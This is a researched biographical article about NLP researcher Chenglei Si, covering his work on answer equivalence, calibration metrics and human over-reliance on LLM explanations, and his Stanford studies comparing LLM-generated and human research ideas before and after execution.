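# Chenglei Si: from question answering at Maryland to automated AI research

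## Education, advisers and collaborators

Chenglei Si is a computer scientist and PhD student in Stanford University's natural language processing (NLP) group. NLP is the branch of computing that deals with human language. Si works on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use them to answer questions, write and code. Si's early papers are about when readers can trust a model's output, and the later ones are about whether a model can do research.

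Si became widely known in 2024 through an experiment comparing research ideas from people and an LLM. With the advisers Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, Si recruited more than 100 NLP researchers, collected ideas from both sources, and had experts score them without knowing which were the LLM's. The experts rated the LLM's ideas higher for novelty and excitement, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, a podcast interview that Si recorded on 1 October 2024. A follow-up study carried such ideas through to finished projects.

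Si's personal page links to coverage of the experiment in Nature News and Newsweek, and lists a talk, "The Dream of Automating Research (Part 1)", given at seven universities, institutes and companies in the autumn of 2024. Much of the interest comes from the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. To do that, they would need good ideas about what to try. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, introduced Si's question in roughly those terms.

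### Timeline

- 2019: Si's first three papers come out, all with Min-Yen Kan. Two of them, on machine translation and on reading comprehension, are the earliest entries in DBLP's *Chenglei Si*, part of a large bibliography of computer science. The third is in the ACL Anthology, the archive of NLP papers, under *Chenglei Si*. It deals with software that spots where scientific articles mention datasets.
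- 2020 to 2023: Jordan Boyd-Graber supervises Si's undergraduate research at the University of Maryland. Boyd-Graber gives these years in a CV, with a Stanford PhD as the next step, so 2023 is the likely year of the degree.
- 2023: The PhD begins. "I came to Stanford last year," Si told The Cognitive Revolution in October 2024.
- 2025: The personal page on which Si is a "2nd Year PhD" has no date, but the last conference trip on it is to Singapore in April 2025. That fits a start in the autumn of 2023.
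- 2025–26: Si is a third-year student in Stanford Data Science's *Chenglei Si*, a profile that was still online in July 2026. Counting from 2023, the third year ended that summer.
- 2026: By June Si is also a founding member of Recursive. The company is building AI that runs experiments on how to improve itself, and it came out of stealth in May, according to Amazon's *Recursive signs 410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*. "Founding member" is a different thing from co-founder. In GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, an investor's announcement, the co-founders are Richard Socher and seven others, and Si is not one of them.

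### Maryland and Jordan Boyd-Graber

The part of Boyd-Graber's work most relevant to Si is question answering (QA), which means getting a computer to correctly answer a question asked in ordinary language. Boyd-Graber approaches QA through trivia more directly than most researchers in the field, and has been faculty adviser to Maryland's quiz team for most of the years since 2010. Boyd-Graber has also taken QANTA, a quiz-playing program, to matches against people. It played a group of *Jeopardy!* champions in Chicago in 2014, beat Ken Jennings, the show's best-known champion, in Seattle in 2015, and beat an all-star quiz bowl team in Atlanta in 2017.

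In quiz bowl, the college game behind much of this work, a moderator reads a long question aloud, starting with obscure clues and ending with easy ones, and players may buzz in at any word. Buzzing early can beat the other team to the answer, but a wrong early answer brings a penalty. A program therefore has to find an answer and judge whether it is good enough to risk. That judgment requires calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

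Si's work at Maryland was clearly related to quiz competitions. In the CV, Boyd-Graber describes Si's undergraduate topic as "Answer Equivalence", the problem a quizmaster faces when a contestant gives a different form of a name from the one on the card and someone must decide whether it counts. Si's next paper with Boyd-Graber was about calibration. The two wrote six papers together between 2021 and 2024, all in some way about whether to believe a model's output. Boyd-Graber may not have assigned these topics, but the laboratory had already been studying when to believe a machine, in front of live audiences, when Si arrived with the same interest.

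During those years, researchers also changed how they got models to perform tasks. In 2021 the usual method was fine-tuning, in which a researcher takes a model that has already learned from general text and trains it further on examples of one task. This changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside it. One of Si's 2021 papers is about making models more robust during fine-tuning. Researchers then began using prompting, which leaves the parameters unchanged. The user steers the model by giving it an instruction, perhaps a few worked examples, and then the case at hand. By October 2022 Si, Boyd-Graber and five others had posted *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, about an LLM from OpenAI.

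The switch to prompting mattered for his later work because fine-tuning needs examples with known right answers, and no such collection exists for coming up with good research ideas. A prompt only needs a description of what is wanted. Prompting was also the topic of the 2024 experiment, in which people and AI both proposed new prompting techniques. On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz agreed with critics that this scope was narrow.

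### Stanford, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto

Si arrived at Stanford wanting "to do something different for my PhD", according to an interview with The Cognitive Revolution. LLMs had become good at reasoning, mathematics and code, and Si, who had spent years doing research, was excited to try automating it. Si recalled that most of the advisers liked the plan too. Work began about a year before the interview, roughly when Si arrived.

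Yang works on human-centred language technology, which studies the people who use a system as well as the system itself. Yang's other papers with Si, besides the idea studies, reflect this approach. *Design2Code* tested whether models could write the code for a web page from a screenshot, using 484 real pages. The team scored the results automatically and had people judge them to check the automatic ranking. *SPHERE*, from 2025, is a standard form for reporting how a team evaluated a system that people and AI use together. It has fields for who took part, when they did so, and how the team knows that the evaluation is sound. The paper applies the form to 39 existing systems.

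Hashimoto is a machine learning researcher who has worked a good deal on how to evaluate models. His first joint paper with Si in DBLP is the 2024 idea experiment, and Si told The Cognitive Revolution that evaluation was the crux of it. Building an agent that generates research ideas is quick, but finding out whether the ideas are good is slow because even human peer review is an imperfect measure.

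In the interview, Labenz brought up the "intelligence explosion", the prospect of AI research speeding itself up without limit. Si replied that Hashimoto, Si's adviser, had warned that the phrase would sound too aggressive in an academic setting, though Si thought it was probably fine on a podcast. Si had been reading Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, and took from it the forecast that by about 2028 AI could do the job of Alec Radford, lead author of OpenAI's first GPT paper. Si found the vision exciting but useless as a benchmark, since there is only one Radford. The experiment compared the model with something closer to the average PhD student, which involves a much more modest claim that, unlike the forecast, an experiment can settle.

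### Other collaborators

Kan, the senior figure on the 2019 papers, is based in Singapore, and Rankless' citation profile *Chenglei Si* lists the translation paper under the National University of Singapore. Shuohang Wang, a co-author in 2019, worked with Si again on the GPT-3 paper in 2022.

From 2020, while working at Maryland, Si also wrote with Zhiyuan Liu and Maosong Sun of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Two of these projects are about Chinese. Models usually read a Chinese character as one indivisible unit. Si and the Tsinghua group first broke each character down by its shape or pronunciation, which gave the model shorter sequences to process. In the pronunciation version, characters that sound alike could be encoded identically, so typing the wrong one no longer caused the model to make mistakes. For the other project, *READIN*, they had people re-enter standard test questions by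 keyboard and by voice, and kept the typing and speech-recognition errors. Strong models often did much worse on the resulting questions. Between 2020 and 2021, Si also worked with a separate group around Yiming Cui and Ting Liu on a similar problem in reading comprehension, where a model that scores well on clean text may fail when the text is altered slightly.

The largest group of Si's collaborators is connected through Boyd-Graber. Chen Zhao, Shi Feng and He He were all his PhD students and now teach at three different universities. He He, whom Hal Daumé III co-advised, was his student as early as 2011.

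- Chen Zhao (Maryland until 2022, then New York University Shanghai) is on four of the six papers that Si wrote with Boyd-Graber, including those on answer equivalence and calibration.
- Shi Feng (Maryland until 2021, later George Washington University) and Daumé (Maryland) joined the 2024 study of whether LLM explanations help people check facts.
- He He (New York University) and Danqi Chen (Princeton) worked with Si and Feng on a 2023 paper about which patterns GPT-3 picks up when its examples fit more than one.

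He He and Feng also co-authored *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, one of three selected papers on Si's personal page. So Si kept working with people from the Maryland network after changing universities and topics.

Sherry Wu of Carnegie Mellon, who publishes as Tongshuang Wu, worked on three papers about people using models. The first was the fact-checking study, and the second was *SPHERE*, with Yang. *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents* followed in 2026 and argues for judging AI agents by how well they work with a person over many rounds.

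The mentors and collaborators Si thanks by name include Michael Bernstein, who works on human-computer interaction at Stanford. DBLP, which runs to 2024, lists no joint paper by the two. Zitong Yang is a newer collaborator who worked with Si on systems that test their own research ideas.

### How Si works

"I'm most productive when focusing on only 1-2 projects every year," Si writes on the personal page. Si prefers ambitious, risky projects, which tend to take longer, and turns down requests to collaborate on anything else.

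This was a change from 2023, for which DBLP lists six conference and journal papers, five of them with Si as first author. Si's name is on six new preprints in 2024, but Si leads only two of them, *Design2Code* and the idea experiment. Most of the rest are surveys with long author lists. The rule holds up well enough if it covers only the projects that Si runs.

Si also reports splitting working time between LLMs and studies of people. Si told The Cognitive Revolution that, for the idea experiment, building the agent took two or three months, while finding the participants and running the human study took about eight.

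## Research on whether a model's answers can be trusted

Si's papers from 2021 to 2023 study whether a model's answers are correct, whether its confidence in them is justified, and whether people can tell when they are wrong. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. If a model is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence for every answer, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help anyone choose which answers to use. The models in these papers are several generations old, so their scores are out of date.

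### Right answers that count as wrong

Researchers usually score QA systems by exact match, which gives credit only when the model's answer has the same wording as an official one. *What's in a Name?* (2021), by Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, gives the example of a model that got no credit for naming Apple's chief executive as "Tim Cook" because the official answer was "Timothy Donald Cook". The problem was already well known. In a 2020 QA competition, human judges rated nearly a third of the answers that failed exact match as definitely or possibly correct.

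To fix this, the team looked up each official answer in Freebase, a large database of people, places and things, and accepted every alias listed there. If the official answer was Sun Life Stadium, a model could now also answer "Joe Robbie Stadium" or "Land Shark Stadium". Scores rose from 34.9% to 36.4% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 18.9% to 19.6% on SQuAD, whose questions people wrote after reading a paragraph of Wikipedia. The score on TriviaQA rose most, from 49.9% to 54.7%, but there the team used aliases that the dataset's makers had already collected from Wikipedia. With Freebase aliases, the TriviaQA score rose about half as much.

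Accepting more answers can raise scores even when the added answers are wrong, so the team read 50 newly accepted answers from each dataset and judged 145 of the 150 correct. Aliases were less reliable in training, where they help decide which passages a model learns from. They raised the score by 0.9 points on Natural Questions under the original scoring, barely raised it on TriviaQA, and lowered it by 0.6 points on SQuAD. The team checked 50 new SQuAD training passages and found 16 wrong. One question asked for the nickname of Everton football club, and the expanded list accepted the club's name, "Everton F.C."

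Most of the paper's headings play on *Romeo and Juliet*. *'Tis but Thy Name* (2022), a later project covering 11 million names, thanked Si's team for "reminding us to have some fun in our literature".

Outside QA, Si's two Chinese-language projects deal with a similar weakness, in which a mistyped or misheard word in the input can cause a model to make mistakes.

### Measuring confidence

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

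ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers 90% confidence, and three of them are right. It gives the other five 30% confidence, and one is right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 30 and 10 points. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is the plain average, 20 points. If a second model gives the same ten answers with 40% confidence in each, its ECE is zero because four of the ten are right, but its confidence is useless for picking out those four.

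Si, Min and colleagues (2022) showed in *Re-Examining Calibration* that expected calibration error (ECE) can be low even when a model's confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. They tested a system that retrieves Wikipedia passages and picks an answer from them. To lower its confidence, they used temperature scaling, a standard method that divides the model's raw scores by a single number. On HotpotQA, a dataset it had not trained on, the system answered 24.5% of questions correctly. Scaling cut ECE from 44.4 to 13.7, but every confidence score then lay between 10% and 50%, with right and wrong answers mixed together. Giving every answer the same confidence produced the lowest ECE of any method they tried. ECE also compares average confidence with accuracy within groups of answers, so an overconfident wrong answer and an underconfident right one in the same group cancel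 out.

They proposed macro-average calibration error (MacroCE), which does not sort answers into groups. The error for a right answer is the gap between its confidence and 100%, and the error for a wrong answer is its confidence. MacroCE is the mean of two averages, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, so a few wrong answers given with high confidence still matter when a model is mostly right. In the example above, the first model scores 37.5 and the second 50, as does any model that gives all its answers the same confidence. On HotpotQA, temperature scaling lowered MacroCE only from 46.2 to 45.6.

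The team also introduced ConsCal, a new way of assigning confidence. They saved five copies of the model at different points in training, and gave the final answer 100% confidence if enough of the copies agreed on it and 0% if they did not. When asked who sang "You'll Be A Woman Soon" in *Pulp Fiction*, the model correctly answered Urge Overkill early in training, but by the end it answered Neil Diamond with 93% confidence, which ConsCal changed to 0%. On Natural Questions, ConsCal cut MacroCE from 44.5 to 31.7, while ECE got slightly worse.

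Si and colleagues asked 20 people to judge which of the system's answers were right, to see which measure better matched what users need. They scored these judgments by F1, which combines the share of right answers people found with the share of their picks that were right. People who saw ConsCal's confidence scored 0.58, against 0.54 with temperature scaling and 0.46 with no confidence shown. Those who saw ConsCal's confidence would have scored 0.64 if they had followed it every time. These results favour MacroCE over ECE, but the evidence is weak because each group had only five people.

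MacroCE has its own drawback in that it discourages honest uncertainty. Because it adds up unsquared distances, a model always does best by reporting 0% or 100%, even when the evidence supports 70%. The Brier score squares the distances, so a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score for that reason.

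### Improving reliability through prompts

Si, Gan and colleagues moved from fine-tuned systems to an LLM in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022), which came out of Si's internship at Microsoft. The paper splits reliability into four parts and mostly compares GPT-3, steered only by prompts, with smaller models fine-tuned for each task.

The first part tested performance on unfamiliar data. On reading-comprehension questions from new sources, GPT-3 scored 77.2 and the fine-tuned RoBERTa model scored 62.1. On PAWS, which contains sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, GPT-3 got 73.7% right and the fine-tuned models got about 40%. But RoBERTa was slightly ahead on HANS, another test with misleading word overlap.

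GPT-3's social bias depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. WinoBias tests whether a model matches pronouns to occupations by stereotype. With balanced examples, GPT-3 was 8.1 points more accurate on ambiguous sentences that fitted the stereotype than on those that went against it. When all the examples were ambiguous sentences that fitted the stereotype, the gap was 51 points. On another test, the team started with a deliberately biased prompt and added an instruction to treat groups equally and choose "unknown" when there was too little information. Accuracy rose from 2.6% to 96.6% on questions that the text left open, but fell from 97.3% to 51.5% on questions that the text answered, because GPT-3 now chose "unknown" far too often.

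To test calibration, the team measured GPT-3's confidence by the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. On Natural Questions, GPT-3 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 18.9, compared with 29.4 for a fine-tuned system. The team also reported the Brier score because ECE has flaws. GPT-3's confidence was more useful for ranking answers than as a percentage. GPT-3 was right on 40.5% of all the questions, but on 83.1% of the tenth it was most confident about. Adding examples to the prompt improved accuracy but didn't reliably improve calibration.

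The last part tested factual knowledge. Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 passages that contradicted answers it had already got right without them, and it switched to the passage's answer about 85% of the time, compared with 33% for a fine-tuned model. A user can therefore update an old model by putting new text in the prompt. But the passages in this test were false, so GPT-3 would also usually repeat an error in its prompt.

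The 2023 paper on in-context learning (learning a task from examples in the prompt) is about a related problem. If every positive review in the examples is also long, the model could learn to classify reviews by sentiment or by length, and the user may not know which.

*Getting MoRE out of Mixture of Language Model Reasoning Experts* (2023), which Si completed as an undergraduate, uses several prompts at once. The team gave Codex, an OpenAI model, four specialised prompts:

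- The factual prompt adds ten retrieved Wikipedia passages.
- The multi-step prompt includes examples with written-out reasoning.
- The maths prompt includes worked solutions.
- The commonsense prompt adds ten related facts that the model has generated itself.

All four versions answer every question. A classifier, trained on 1,200 questions with known answers, then estimates how likely each answer is to be right. It uses the type of prompt, the wording of the question, the model's confidence and how much the four answers agree. The system gives the answer with the highest score, or gives no answer if that score is below a threshold.

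Across 12 datasets, the system got 57.6% of questions right, against 49.6% for the best single prompt. Taking the most common answer got 43.6%, so agreement among the answers is useful only alongside the other clues. The system helped most in deciding when to decline a question. If users wanted 80% of the answers they received to be right, it could answer 45.9% of the questions, compared with 32.4% when it relied on Codex's own probabilities. It needs the computing for four answers to every question.

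The team also tested the system on 20 people. Those who saw all four answers and their scores judged the final answer correctly 67.5% of the time, compared with 57% for those who saw only the final answer. Even with the extra information, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and they were more confident when they misjudged.

### When explanations mislead people

For *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues recruited 80 crowdworkers, who each judged 20 claims true or false. The claims came from a game in which people write statements based on Wikipedia to fool other players. One group of sixteen saw only the claims, and four other groups of sixteen each got a different kind of help. The mid-2023 version of ChatGPT wrote the study's explanations of the claims from retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs, and it reached the right verdict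 on 78% of the claims.

At first sight the explanations did well. People who read them were right 74% of the time and took about a minute per claim. People who read the Wikipedia paragraphs were right 73% of the time and took two and a half minutes. Without help, accuracy was 59%. The results look very different once the claims are split by whether ChatGPT's ordinary, one-sided explanation reached the right verdict:

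| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. Accepting a system's output when it is wrong is called over-reliance. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Those who caught an error most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself.

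The contrasting arguments reduced over-reliance, but they also took away a verdict that was usually right. Accuracy rose 21 points where ChatGPT had been wrong and fell 14 points where it had been right. Because ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, overall accuracy fell. On these figures, showing both sides would improve accuracy only if the model were right less than about 60% of the time. Combining the explanation with the retrieved passages took as long as reading the passages alone and was not significantly better. Si and colleagues concluded that reading the passages was still the more reliable choice. The groups were small and the claims unusually tricky, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyday use.

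### Calibration and reliance in 2026

Newer models are better calibrated on some tasks but still overconfident on hard ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on hard logic questions and underconfident on easy science questions. One task was to predict a person's age at death to within a year, given the person's sex and current age. The models' stated confidence was 34%, but their actual chance of being right was below 10%.

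The best models in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, each had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), close to the one human volunteer's 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than someone who guesses at random on four-option questions and always reports 25% confidence. One of those five, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among the newest, so newer models are not always better calibrated.

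The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can be much larger in research. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. On the 87 that counted, it put its chances at 62% on average but settled 9, or about 10%. Part of the gap probably comes from the selection, because choosing problems with high estimates favors overestimates. Higher estimates still went with more success, as they had with GPT-3. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70.

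People still over-rely on explanations too. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested Si's idea of two-sided explanations on difficult science and maths problems, where half of the AI's answers were wrong. People accepted 58% of the wrong answers when they read an argument in favour, 54% with no explanation, and 47% when they read both sides. These differences are modest, with 25 people per group, but they fit Si's results. Two-sided explanations did better overall than one-sided ones in this study, where the AI was wrong much more often than in Si's.

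In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles. LLM explanations made people faster, but they caught fewer errors. Three retrieved passages also saved time, and people judged the details about as well with them as with the whole article. This supports Si's preference for showing the evidence.

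The one clear result in the other direction comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). People answering questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors when they saw its explanations and from 27.5% when they saw only its answers. With explanations, they also accepted more of its correct answers. This is probably because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the reasoning, whereas someone reading about an unfamiliar moon or baseball manager has to trust the facts they are given.

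## Experiments comparing AI and human research ideas

### Why Si changed subject

Si's Stanford project before the idea experiment was *Design2Code*, in which a program could measure how closely a model's output matched a screenshot of the target web page. Research ideas can't be scored this way because there is no right answer to compare them with.

On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Si named two influences on the move from question answering to automated research. One was work on self-improving AI, which might be needed once AI is too smart for people to improve. The other was software that assists researchers, which human-computer interaction researchers had been building for years. Si wanted to go further and automate the whole research process.

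Si gave the talk "The Dream of Automating Research" that autumn and explained the reasoning in a spring 2025 lecture, *How Far Are We From Automating AI Research*. Si argued that research is important but hard to scale, while LLMs keep getting better. One program could propose thousands of ideas, and another could test them all and keep the ones that work. Other groups had already built similar systems, but nobody knew how good they were, because the groups had relied on a few reviewers or on LLM judges and had not compared the systems with human researchers.

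A research idea can be good because it is novel or because it is effective. It is novel if it differs from what researchers have already done. For example, Si liked an AI idea to have a model write sample answers for each level of uncertainty, then check which sample a new answer most resembled. Si called it "really weird" and had never seen anything like it. An idea is effective if its method works better than existing ones. An expert in the field can judge novelty by reading the proposal, but can only guess at effectiveness until someone runs the experiment.

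### The 2024 experiment

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 researchers to write one idea each and 79 to review ideas. Of the 104 participants, 24 did both. The writers, mostly PhD students, had ten days and received $300 each, with another $1,000 for each of the five best ideas. They chose from seven topics within prompting, including bias, coding and factual accuracy. The team matched each human idea with an AI idea on the same topic, so that neither side could gain by picking more exciting topics.

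The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from Anthropic. For each topic, the agent searched for related papers and generated 4,000 short ideas, using prompts that included a random selection of the papers and six worked examples. A program removed near-duplicates. The model then compared the remaining proposals in pairs over five rounds, and the winner of each comparison got a point. The team chose pairwise comparison because Claude was poor at predicting a paper's review score but, when given one accepted and one rejected paper, could pick the accepted one 71.4% of the time.

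Reviewers scored three sets of 49 ideas:

- ideas by the human writers
- AI ideas that the agent had ranked highest
- AI ideas that Si had picked by hand from everything the agent produced

Only 17 ideas were in both AI sets, so Si and the agent often disagreed about which were best.

Writing style could have revealed whether an idea came from a human or an AI, so all the proposals followed the same template and an LLM rewrote them in one style. Si checked that the rewriting preserved the content of the human ideas. In a small test, experts then identified the source correctly only half the time, no better than guessing.

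The reviewers wrote 298 reviews without knowing the sources. These are the average scores, from 1 to 10, with each idea counted once:

| | Human ideas | AI ideas, agent's ranking | AI ideas, Si's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

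The team tested the differences in three ways: by treating each review separately, by averaging the scores for each idea, and by comparing the scores each reviewer gave to AI and human ideas. The last test accounted for reviewers who disliked prompting research and marked everything down. Both sets of AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on novelty in all three tests. Only the set Si selected did so on excitement, and the differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness were never significant. Yang and Hashimoto had expected no difference, whereas Si had expected the AI ideas to do better.

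Si told The Cognitive Revolution that nine of the ten ideas with the highest overall scores came from AI. If the ranking included both sets of AI ideas, six or seven of the top ten would have come from AI by chance alone, which makes the result less striking.

Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers often found the AI ideas vague or impractical. One proposal involved fine-tuning BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, although the agent had been instructed to consider feasibility. Human ideas tended to stay closer to existing work. One reviewer wrote, "I don't think this will be a groundbreaking finding, but it will probably work."

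The agent also repeated itself. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, even though the prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them. The number of distinct ideas levelled off as the agent generated more. Si said in the interview that the topics might contain only so many ideas, or the model might be the limit, and that the team had tried only a simple remedy. Partly because of the duplicates, the team spent slightly more on using the models than the roughly $30,000 it paid people.

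LLMs were also poor judges of the finished proposals. Si and colleagues took the ideas with the highest and lowest review scores and tested whether LLMs could tell them apart. The best LLM judge was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement among the human reviewers was only slightly higher, at 56.1%. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers about language models at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, reached 71.9%. Experts seem to agree much less about proposals than about papers with results.

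### What happened when people carried out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) next recruited 43 researchers to turn the ideas into projects. Each researcher chose familiar topics and received a random idea from within them, without being told whether it came from a person or AI. Nineteen carried out human ideas and 24 AI ideas. Participants had three months and spent an average of 103 hours. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method, and the team checked every change. Each participant submitted code and a short paper, and 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews.

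The scores for the same 43 ideas before and after execution were:

| | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.912 | 4.903 | 5.778 | 4.729 |
| Excitement | 4.404 | 4.482 | 5.653 | 3.896 |
| Effectiveness | 4.833 | 4.782 | 6.003 | 4.125 |
| Overall | 4.596 | 3.968 | 5.382 | 3.406 |

An idea's ideation-execution gap is the change in its scores from the proposal to the finished project. On effectiveness, the AI ideas fell by 1.88 points and the human ideas by 0.05, a difference of 1.83 points. This difference took the AI ideas from a lead of 1.17 points before execution to a deficit of 0.66 points afterwards.

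The difference in drops is statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the final deficit of 0.66 points is not (p = 0.27). These p-values imply a standard error, the typical size of chance variation, of roughly half a point for both. Chance could easily produce a deficit of 0.66 points among 43 ideas, but would rarely produce a difference of 1.83. Si and colleagues also point out that comparing each idea with itself removes differences in quality between ideas, but this probably helped little here because an idea's score before execution was only weakly related to its score afterwards.

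If each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the human ideas are significantly ahead on effectiveness, excitement, soundness and overall score. But reviews of the same project are not independent. When each idea counted once, the team could not confirm its preregistered hypothesis that human and AI ideas would score differently after execution. The AI ideas lost their lead, but the experiment does not show that the human ideas were better.

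Some of the drop may also come from which ideas happened to be in the second study. AI ideas led human ideas by 1.17 points on expected effectiveness among the 43 ideas in that study, but by only 0.4 to 0.5 points across the full 2024 experiment. Ideas with unusually high scores tend to score lower the next time, even if they haven't changed. With the smaller starting lead, AI ideas would still have fallen about 1.1 points further than human ideas, rather than 1.83, but the evidence would be weaker.

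The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. When they read proposals, many assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they could see when it didn't, as well as any missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. One AI-generated idea for making a model more empathetic was little better than a basic prompt for empathy. Si said in *AI hypotheses lag human ones when put to the test* (2025), a *Science* news article, that exciting words can fool reviewers until the code shows that an idea is "a fancy or novel phrasing of a known technique".

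Changes made during the projects explain only a small part of why the AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores. Participants made about three types of change to each idea, whether it came from AI or a person. They replaced planned human evaluations with automatic ones in six projects based on AI ideas and in none based on human ideas. In one of the six, a reviewer had been excited by the plan to consult native speakers, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. But the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further when the team excluded all six projects.

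### From "more novel" to "better research"

In the 2024 study, experts rated AI ideas as more novel and more exciting than human ones. This suggests that AI ideas would lead to better research only if experts can tell from a proposal how well a project will turn out, and the second study undermines that assumption. Among AI ideas, those with higher excitement scores before the projects were carried out tended to get somewhat lower scores afterwards.

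Reviewers did judge the AI proposals more novel, but it is less certain that the ideas were new, since their novelty scores also fell by about a point after execution. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, had 13 experts look for existing work behind 50 research documents written by LLMs. The experts judged 24% to be paraphrased or substantially borrowed from existing work without credit. Si's reviewers had a more general task, although 80 of their 298 reviews linked to earlier papers to argue that an idea was not new.

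### Objections and later evidence

The second study recruited 66 people, and 23 did not finish. Si and colleagues report that one project stopped because the idea was too vague and that the other participants left for personal reasons. In the lecture, while the study was still running, Si counted 11 people who had quit and eight who had stopped replying, whose reasons are hard to know for sure. If participants were more likely to abandon weak AI ideas than weak human ones, the remaining AI projects would look better than they should, and the real drop would be larger than measured. If the reverse happened, the real drop would be smaller. More people finished projects with AI ideas (24) than with human ones (19), so there is no sign that participants avoided the AI ideas, but these numbers can't rule out either bias.

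The human writers may not have offered their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea specifically for the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas. This weakens any claim that AI beat experts in 2024, but it doesn't explain why the AI ideas' scores fell so much further in 2025. Si and colleagues acknowledged the problem and planned to store AI ideas before the papers accepted at EMNLP, a major NLP conference, came out, and then compare the two.

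*IdeaTaste* (2026) similarly compares proposals from six newer models with papers from 2026. Reviewers rated the papers higher. On execution, proposals that matched no human paper trailed the papers by almost twice as much as proposals that matched one, which fits Si's finding that unusual ideas can disappoint in practice. Reviewers thought 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers were AI-generated, so any prejudice against AI could have affected the ratings.

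The same study is relevant to the objection that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is old. Among its six models, the newer and more capable ones did not come up with more of the ideas that human researchers had pursued. But nobody in that study carried out randomly assigned AI and human ideas, as Si's participants did, so it cannot show how large the ideation-execution gap would be with a 2026 model.

Dan Weld, chief scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, raised a related objection in *AI hypotheses lag human ones when put to the test*. He pointed out that Si's team had used a single LLM, and said that several AI tools working from highly cited studies by leading specialists might have done better.

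Si's team chose prompting because participants could test the ideas quickly and without expensive hardware. The team accepted that other fields might give different results. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, covered biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They had 26 LLMs propose hypotheses based on scientists' recent papers, and 6,749 of the scientists rated the hypotheses. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the study repeats only the proposal stage of Si's work.

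As in the 2024 study, LLM judges agreed only weakly with experts, with correlations no higher than 0.35. Models without step-by-step reasoning produced hypotheses very similar to one another, much as Si's agent had, but reasoning models were more varied. The scientists had different priorities from Si's reviewers. Their willingness to adopt a hypothesis depended more on how likely it was to be true than on how novel it was. A lead in novelty may therefore matter less in those fields than it did in Si's experiment.

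In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found that AI research trailed human research by 2.23 standard deviations in idea quality and 0.90 in execution. This gives some support to Si's concern about the quality of AI ideas, although here AI also did the execution. In Si's study, people carried out every project, and reviewers rated the code equally well whether the idea came from AI or a person.

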